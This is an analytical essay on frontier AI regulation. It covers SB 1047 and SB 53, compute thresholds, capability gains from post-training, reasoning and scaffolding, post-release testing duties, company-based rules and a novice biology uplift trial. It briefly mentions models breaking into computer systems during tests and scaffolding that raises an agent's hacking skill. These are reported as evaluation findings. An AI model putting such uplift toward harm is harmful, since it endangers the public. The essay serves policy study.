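Newsom (2024) rejected the bill on 29 September without mentioning emergent abilities or either study. He objected mainly to the threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models, although "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This is an objection to premise 5, that governments can identify the dangerous models in advance, and it assumes that small models may also have unexpected capabilities.

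The governor did not share the eight organisations' view that the harms were theoretical. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis would need measures that change before an ability appears, so the reanalyses could have helped him explain what he meant. He pointed instead to the US AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren had used the same five words in her letter of 7 August. This does not prove that he took them from her, but it suggests that the language of immature science and unproven risk had reached his office. His message shows no sign of the studies.

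### After the veto

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not require developers to vouch for a model before training it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed further concessions in its 2025 analysis. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and developers would send state officials confidential summaries of their assessments of internal models instead of publishing them. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had both signed the letter quoting the Bath research, opposed it.

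Talk of jumps returned in 2025 in a different sense. A press release from Wiener's office quoted California's expert group, which had found that companies' own reports revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". The experts seem to have meant large differences in test results between one model and the next. Such differences can occur even when capability rises smoothly with compute, if the developer used much more compute for the newer model, so the reanalyses do not count against the group's finding.

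Some opponents of SB 1047 objected to state regulation of frontier AI, an argument that outlived the bill and did not depend on models' abilities. Lofgren and Eshoo thought states should defer to Congress, and Andreessen Horowitz called the bill an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. Trump made the same complaint in his December 2025 order against state rules. A federal law that overrode state rules would affect both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whether models improve suddenly or smoothly. OpenAI called for national rules in 2026, consistent with its argument two years earlier that the national security risks in SB 1047 were a federal matter.

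## The argument restated for post-training, tools and reasoning models

The reanalyses concern models of different sizes, but advocates of early regulation also make an argument about a single model. People can improve a finished model through further training, tools or longer reasoning, so one test before release cannot establish what it will be able to do. This argument relies on added abilities, kind (c), and does not require them to appear suddenly with scale.

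Anderljung and colleagues included this part of the argument in their 2023 white paper, calling it post-deployment enhancements. They compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools, and concluded that regulation should cover development, release and later enhancement. They did not estimate how large the later gains might be.

### Putting a number on later gains

Five months after the white paper, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on 14 techniques for improving a finished model. One technique raises maths scores and another raises coding scores, so the gains have no common unit. The team used training compute as the unit. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get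 the same improvement without it:

CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. For example, researchers had a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 write 100 answers to each maths word problem, and trained a second model to pick the best one. The small model then beat the 175-billion-parameter version, which had the same extra training on maths problems but no help choosing answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain, C′/C, was more than 26.

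The table gives some of their other estimates. "One-off cost" is the compute used for any extra training, as a share of the original training compute. "Running cost" is the compute used per answer, compared with the unimproved model.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
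| Showing a few solved examples | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
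| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. This matters for regulation because many organisations that cannot afford to train a frontier model could afford to improve one.

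The individual figures are unreliable, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments, and a large gain on a test may only mean that more training compute barely raises scores on that test. Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting is probably too high, because it relies on a version of PaLM that Google had undertrained for its size, and data from other models gave much lower values. The figure for InstructGPT is based on how often people preferred its answers, which is what its developers had trained it to improve.

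The measure also fails when no model can do a task at all without the technique. A model with no way to run programs can't run one however much compute went into its training, so C′ does not exist. Techniques like this are the most likely to surprise a regulator, and Davidson and colleagues could not put a number on them. They also did not know how gains combine, though they suspected that two techniques worth a factor of 10 each would together be worth much less than 100. They left open whether there is a ceiling.

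### What reasoning models changed

The most important later addition was reasoning. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning in post-training and with more compute for each answer. Neither required a larger pre-training run.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applied the compute-equivalent gain to reasoning models. The researchers fitted a curve of test scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's ordinary models. They then took the compute at which the curve matched o1's score and divided it by the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates ranged from 1 to 100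 around a central value of 10, with roughly half the gain coming from the new training and half from longer thinking. The researchers had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and they call the estimates highly uncertain.

Reasoning helped on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, but about 10 per cent showed essentially no improvement. In one of these, a model has to guess where a photograph was taken. Gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers during training. The researchers still found it hard to predict how much reasoning would help on a given benchmark.

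Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, examines what this means for governance in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He distinguishes two uses of inference compute, the compute a model uses to produce answers. A company can use it to serve customers' requests, or it can use it during training, by having a model reason at length and then training a new model on the results.

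In the first case, the same finished model gets better at a task when it runs with more compute. Ord cites estimates that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the gains often level off once inference compute has increased a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold. Companies keep raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also weakens the link between a model's training compute and its abilities, which weakens any legal threshold based on training compute.

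Ord thinks that heavy use of inference would make the arrival of a powerful model less abrupt, because each copy would be expensive to run and fewer could run at once. But someone who wants help with a weapon needs good answers to only a few questions. They could use a weaker model and spend heavily on each answer, so more models could be dangerous if misused.

In the second case, a company's best model may improve without anyone outside knowing. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The developers had the program play using a search through possible moves, trained it to imitate the stronger moves the search found, and repeated the cycle. After 36 hours it had surpassed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it could play at a professional level even without the search. Ord notes that nobody had visibly made this work for language models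 by October 2025, and that it may stall early. If it did work, tests at release would come after most of the improvement had happened. He therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

Post-training can also use a lot of compute. Ord reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, with little apparent improvement. OpenAI did better by concentrating on post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

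### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Scaffolding can change a score as much as reasoning does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the organisation behind it published results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). In the Standard harness, the model had to write down whatever it wanted to remember from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's own reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed for its models. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

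| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so the extra ability did not come from spending more.

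ARC Prize warns that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with its own developer's features. Many reports ignored the difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's adapter score of 99.9 per cent circulated beside the Standard score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol.

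The higher score is the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know what a determined user could do with a model. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had shown that older models were affected too. Its researchers were puzzled by Sol's low scores, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scores tripled when they switched on the same two features. The model was the same, but testers without those settings had missed much of its ability (b).

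The example is limited evidence about danger. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Both of Astra's scores also appeared on the same day, so nobody added an ability later. Astra blurred the line between model and scaffolding when, in a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote its own tools for individual games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted patrols' movements.

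### How much scaffolding usually matters

Studies disagree about how much scaffolding affects performance, partly because they use different baselines. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on one set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent with scaffolding designed for software engineering and 34 per cent with a generalist design. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 percentage points. Differences shrink when both designs suit the task. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found gaps of at most 8 points between coding scaffolds running the same model, although one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

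METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that commercial coding products did not reliably get more out of two models than the fairly simple scaffolding METR uses to measure task length. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's scaffolding in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamplings. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex did so in only 14.5 per cent. Competent testers can therefore sometimes match the best products available at the time, but these results don't show whether they could match future products.

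The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that published results on a set of programming tasks ranged from 23 to 39 per cent for GPT-4o, depending on the scaffolding, but only from 73 to 78 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on scaffolding, but his results went against it. He tested five models with three kinds of scaffolding on GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, gained the most from structured scaffolding, up to 28 points.

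That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. One of the three scaffolds also had different tools from the other two, and Starace switched reasoning off for every model. The result still shows that testers cannot assume the problem will fade as models improve. They also cannot find the best scaffolding once and reuse it, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that an advantage measured on one model does not carry over to another.

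### Duties that continue after release

If abilities keep changing, a test result needs a date and a list of conditions, and somebody has to repeat the test. Davidson and colleagues concluded that testers should use the best enhancements available, because attackers will. For abilities that depend on compute, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) recommends that assessors raise the compute budget until performance stops improving, and show that it has stopped. The researchers found that even small compute budgets could substantially improve an AI agent's hacking skills. Ord similarly argues that tests of reasoning models should assume users will use a lot of compute for inference.

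Repeating the tests at fixed intervals catches gradual change. It also makes sense to repeat them after events such as a new version of the model, a new tool or a larger reasoning allowance. AISI did this when it re-tested the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. Testing every old model after every new technique would be too expensive, but a regulator could begin with the most capable models still in use.

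Even the best test misses enhancements that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's policy at the time included such a buffer. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and treated the danger level as reached if the model passed half the tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for relying on a buffer without saying which enhancements the company had tried or what forecasts justified the buffer's size.

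Developers that run a model on their own computers can watch how customers use it, block a risky enhancement and limit access if somebody discovers a dangerous technique. Davidson and colleagues think such monitoring might reduce the need for both buffers and exhaustive testing before release. This is an argument for lighter rules at release, provided that the developer accepts heavier ones afterwards.

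The remaining duty would fall on people other than the original developer. A company that trains a model further on chemistry data, or builds an agent around it, may create an ability that the developer never had a chance to test. Davidson and colleagues warned that a system for monitoring large training runs would not detect such cheap modifications. Lawmakers could require anyone who substantially increases a model's dangerous abilities to test the result and report it, much as the developer had to for the original. "Substantially" is difficult to define, since the modifier may not know whether the increase qualifies until after the test.

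### Whether the argument proves too much

Any model could be enhanced in some way nobody has thought of. If that possibility justifies regulatory duties, it seems to justify them for every model, including small ones on a student's laptop.

The best reply is that enhancements have so far added a limited amount of capability, which a rule can allow for. Ord cites an estimate that the compute used to train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a technique equivalent to using 10 times as much training compute matches about 17 months of growth, and one equivalent to using 25 times as much matches two years. A model several years behind any dangerous level would remain below it even after such a gain, so there is no reason to burden its developer.

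This reply depends on how reliable the limit is. The effects of different techniques can add up, nobody has found their ceiling, and the unit doesn't work for tasks that need tools. The group of clearly safe models will also shrink as the frontier advances, because each year more older models will be near a level that was once out of reach. These doubts justify a wider margin and regular revision, but not a duty on every model.

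### Whether the gains can be forecast

A second objection accepts that models improve after training but denies that this is a surprise. Somebody who read Davidson and colleagues in 2023 could have guessed that the next big technique would help about as much as the earlier ones. That guess would have been a good one, because Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning was a factor of 10. The 2023 list already contained the ingredients, including chain-of-thought prompting and training a model on its own correct solutions. On this view, a regulator could add the expected gain to each test result and do nothing more.

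METR already relies partly on extrapolation. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it aggressively extrapolated its trend in task length over the following six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk for the threats it considered. It added that it could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough.

Forecasts of the average gain are less reliable for particular abilities. Someone who expected an average gain of a factor of 10 could not have inferred that reasoning models would excel at mathematics and gain almost nothing at working out where photographs were taken. The forecast also depends on how well testers used the earlier models. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of a set of programming tasks when testers made little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2 per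 cent when they made more. Extending a trend from the lower scores would give a different date for the same ability than extending one from the higher scores. Another study he cites found that when scaffolding changes, the ranking of models is stable but predictions of their scores get worse. A ranking is of little use to a regulator who needs to know whether a model has passed a fixed level of danger.

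Forecasting therefore helps to choose the size of a safety buffer and how often to re-test. It cannot replace the tests, which are also how the forecaster learns that the trend no longer holds.

### The burden on open models

Duties on people who modify a model after its release would be most burdensome when anyone can download the model's parameters. Thousands of students, companies and hobbyists adapt such models. Few of them could pay to test for dangerous abilities, and criminals would ignore the duties. Anderljung and colleagues themselves call open release an important public good, because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models.

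Ord's analysis is slightly reassuring for developers of open models. If good performance needs a lot of inference compute, free model weights are worth less to users who cannot afford to run them, and their spread is less worrying. Ord has since become more cautious about this. The abstract of his first version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), said in February that inference scaling would "lower the importance" of open models. In October he wrote that it would "somewhat" lower it. The exception for a few high-stakes tasks also covers the misuse that regulators fear most.

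Lawmakers could spare most modifiers by exempting small changes and research that nobody deploys, and by limiting the duty to companies that sell or publish a modified frontier model. Criminals would still ignore the duty, and nobody can recall parameters once they have been downloaded. The original developer would therefore have to train and equip the model as a well-funded outsider might, until the gains levelled off, before publishing it. This duty is heavier than the one the developer of a hosted model would face, but it is easier to satisfy than the white paper's suggestion of keeping dangerous abilities out of open release until safe deployment is "demonstrably feasible". A developer can show which methods it tried, but it can't prove that no other method would bring out dangerous abilities.

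## Choosing which models to cover before their abilities are known

A duty to test models for dangerous abilities must specify which models it covers. It can't cover only models that have already shown such an ability, because the tests are meant to find it. Lawmakers must therefore select models by something they can measure earlier, which is only a proxy for danger. Premise 5, that governments can identify the models at issue in advance, requires a good enough proxy.

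### Three options from the 2023 white paper

In Appendix A, Anderljung and colleagues looked for a definition that a developer could apply before building a model, so it had to refer to the model's planned data, algorithms and compute rather than its test scores. They admitted that nobody had a rigorous way to tell whether a planned model would be dangerous, and they made no firm recommendation.

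The simplest option was a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. One proposed threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, which by public estimates would have cost close to $100 million or more. A compute threshold is objective, developers can check it while planning a training run, and anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. But training methods improve, so the same compute produces more capable models each year, and a model just below the threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous.

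To correct for this, the threshold could fall over time according to new models' benchmark scores, much as American law adjusts many dollar amounts for inflation. This would keep the threshold in line with general ability, but it would follow a particular dangerous ability only if that ability rose along with the benchmarks.

Regulators could instead cover only models likely to outperform the most capable model already shown to lack dangerous abilities. The covered group would shrink as regulators learned more. However, a planned model might use less compute than the safe one but have a better algorithm or dataset, and regulators would need sensitive technical details to judge whether the difference mattered. This option also depends on showing that a model is safe, and a test that finds no dangerous abilities does not prove that the model has none.

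Anderljung and colleagues pointed out another gap in any compute threshold: a developer could publish a model just below it, and someone else could train the model further until its total training compute passed the threshold. They suggested minimal rules for publishing models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold, but found none of the options fully satisfying.

### Thresholds in laws and bills

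Lawmakers chose which models to cover by setting fixed compute thresholds. Biden's 2023 executive order contained the first working one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and others followed.

| Instrument | Training compute | Other criteria | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, October 2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Commerce Department could revise the criteria | Revoked January 2025 |
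| EU AI Act (adopted June 2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission can add smaller models; developers can contest their status | Rules apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $100 million in training compute | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California, September 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
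| RAISE Act (New York, December 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |

Illinois has also acted, with SB 315. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states with frontier safety statutes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state and international rules largely agree on what developers should do but differ on what to govern.

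When the European Commission considers adding a smaller model, it can weigh the model's number of parameters, training data and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, also allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops. The Center for Data Innovation notes that SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

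The Commission has been slow to use this power. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. If the threshold stays the same, a rule intended for the most advanced models would cover many ordinary ones, and the regulator would have to spread its few experts across all of them.

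### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the most detailed defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each link is imperfect. They cite apparent jumps in ability as one reason why the link between loss and ability is unreliable.

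They still prefer compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A compute threshold is also harder to evade than one based on test results. A company can choose tests on which its model will do badly, but if it cuts its compute without improving its methods, it gets a weaker model. Compute also rises with the cost of training. Assuming an optimistic rental price for chips, they estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70 million and one of 10²⁵ costs $7 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

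Heim and Koessler want the threshold to act only as an "initial filter". A crude measure should trigger light duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The EU uses similar filters elsewhere. It places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and its chemicals law bases companies' duties on the tonnage they make or import.

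This reasoning favours lighter duties over licences. If the filter catches a harmless model, lighter duties make the developer pay for some unnecessary tests, while a licence requirement could delay a useful product for months.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, co-wrote the 2023 white paper. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

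Part of her case is that small models often beat large ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. The larger models were older, so these results support the claim that a threshold goes out of date more strongly than the claim that size doesn't matter among models of the same age.

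In her example from biology, one model was trained with six times the executive order's threshold of 10²³ FLOP but did not seem clearly riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data, because the much higher general threshold would then apply.

Her main objection is that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Justifying a number requires knowing roughly at what scale a danger appears, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities arrive at which scale. This argument uses premise 1 against premise 5, because if nobody can predict abilities from scale, scale is a weak stand-in for danger.

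Defenders face the same tension because their case relies on predictability. Caputo (2025) notes that scaling laws let regulators use the resources that go into a new model to roughly predict how much of an advance it will be. That holds for average performance, but a regulator concerned that a model could help people with weapons needs to predict that specific ability.

The two premises are compatible if the threshold has a more modest purpose. If abilities are unpredictable, regulators can't claim that danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, but they can still decide to look first at models larger than any yet tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the largest models. On this view, the threshold marks the limit of experience and should rise as people learn more about the models below it. The EU's threshold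 no longer marks that limit. The argument also assumes that new abilities come mainly from scale, which became doubtful soon after both papers appeared.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked on an index of several measures, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. This would make the regulator's workload steadier. However, the top tenth might include only harmless models one year and exclude dangerous ones the next. Developers also could not know a model's rank before training it, so the rule could not apply to planned models.

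### What a count of training compute leaves out

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses them to show how the bill would have become outdated. The smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at maths and coding, but it almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both fields.

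Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, because post-training usually took about 1 per cent as much and they thought it unlikely to lift a model past others with many times its pre-training compute. The advice about counting is now outdated, since xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Their forecast was more accurate. They suggested that regulators might allow a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future techniques, and Epoch AI later estimated the average gain from reasoning at about that size. The buffer would have covered that average gain, but not the larger gains in maths and coding or any further gains from later techniques.

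Counting all training compute, as the EU and California intend, also requires deciding what belongs in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that had to restart. Two states could answer differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could exploit a rule that ignores discarded branches of training.

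Even a perfect count of training compute would omit inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds none that imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses after training. Ord explained in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that adding this compute would be hard because the total would depend on how people use the model. A customer who let a model reason for longer could push it over the threshold without any action by the developer.

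Compute becomes a still weaker guide to ability as training gets more efficient. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, the central estimate that Bengio and colleagues report, a result that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of that result from $70 million to about $1 million. On these rough figures, a threshold lowered in step with ability would soon cover university laboratories and start-ups, while a fixed threshold would miss models that had once been cause for concern.

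Developers can also speed this up through distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this could keep a capable model below the threshold.

### Test results as the trigger

Newsom complained that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, which suggests selecting models by what they can do. Heim and Koessler agree that abilities are more closely related to risk than compute is. But a rule based on abilities could not apply before a model is trained. Tests of abilities are also slow and expensive, and companies can influence the results.

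Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has an incentive not to look for one. The public relies heavily on companies to investigate their own models, so such a rule could leave everyone knowing less about those models.

Having someone else run the tests removes much of that incentive. Trump's June 2026 order relies on classified tests, but developers cannot easily predict their results. Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". If true, that would make it even harder for developers to predict whether they can release a model.

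Regulators could also require developers to run a short early test and reserve the heavier duties for models that score above a set level. They would still have to decide which developers must run the test. A student who trains a small model should not have to report to a government, and regulators can only exempt the student by using a measure available before testing, such as compute or spending. Test results are therefore better suited to deciding how heavy a developer's duties should be than to deciding who must test.

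### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to determine which models are dangerous. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States work at the frontier. These firms change more slowly than their models, so legislators would seldom need to revise the rule.

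They compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Some dangers at an AI company, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system, also have nothing to do with any particular model.

This approach would address capability surprises that arise because an ability goes undetected (b), is added later by the company itself (c) or is not disclosed (e). A covered company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Nobody would need to decide whether a stronger checkpoint or a new set of tools counted as a new model. The duty would apply to o1-mini despite its small size, and to OpenAI's mathematics model even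 though it is unreleased.

Spending is probably a better test than revenue, because a laboratory with wealthy investors and few customers could train a frontier model while earning far less than the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53. A company might split its spending or revenue among subsidiaries to stay under a limit, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. With so few firms at the frontier, the split would also be obvious.

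Legislators can also combine the two approaches by using a model's compute as the trigger and then regulating the whole company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 already works partly like this, since it requires large developers to report on their internal use of frontier models. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory body, under consideration in the US executive branch, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Such a body would still need a definition of its members.

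For now, a government can identify the companies likely to produce the next capability surprise more reliably than it can identify the model. Premise 5 therefore holds for frontier developers but is much less certain for individual models.

Company-based rules will cover most of the danger only while dangerous abilities remain expensive to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that these rules would miss much of it if models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons. They doubt that strict limits on possessing such models would work without close international cooperation, and they fear that government attempts to impose them would threaten personal liberty. They have no good answer beyond heavy spending on defences. The rules would also miss a small firm that adds a dangerous ability to somebody else's model, because the firm's budget would be far below $1 billion.

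## Whether to act before harm is shown

Lawmakers who have settled which companies or models to cover still need a reason to act before any harm has occurred. The 2023 argument is that some unexpected abilities could cause severe harm (premise 2) and that acting only after release is too late (premise 3). At the time, the available evidence was mostly expert judgement and a few early examples. Since then, researchers have run a controlled laboratory experiment with novices, testers have measured how quickly advanced abilities spread, and models have broken into real computer systems during tests.

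### Novices in a laboratory

Exam results make the biological danger look serious. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A beginner with good advice may still fail in the laboratory, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured beginners' actual performance in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

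Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. All participants received objectives but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

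| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance, and the difference on growing cells falls just short of the usual standard for ruling chance out. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

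The specialist forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Earlier capability surprises mostly came from underestimating models, but these forecasters overestimated how much a model's knowledge would help a person in the lab.

But the trial is weak evidence that the danger is small. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates. Only nine people completed the core tasks, which left a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps, and tested models that are now more than a year old. Four in ten people with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The researchers warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate or as a guide to models with extra tools.

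The average result for undergraduates is also weak evidence about a trained biologist who lacks one piece of know-how. Premise 2 is only that some abilities *could* cause severe harm, so the trial does not refute it. But it is a measured example of the evaluation gap between exam scores and real work.

### From ability to harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain this gap more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the bar exam,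 but that is little evidence of whether it can practise law. Electricity's effect did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods may improve suddenly, but claim that economic effects will still take decades because firms and institutions have to reorganise around a new tool. If that is right, a government surprised by what a model can do would usually have time to anticipate the consequences.

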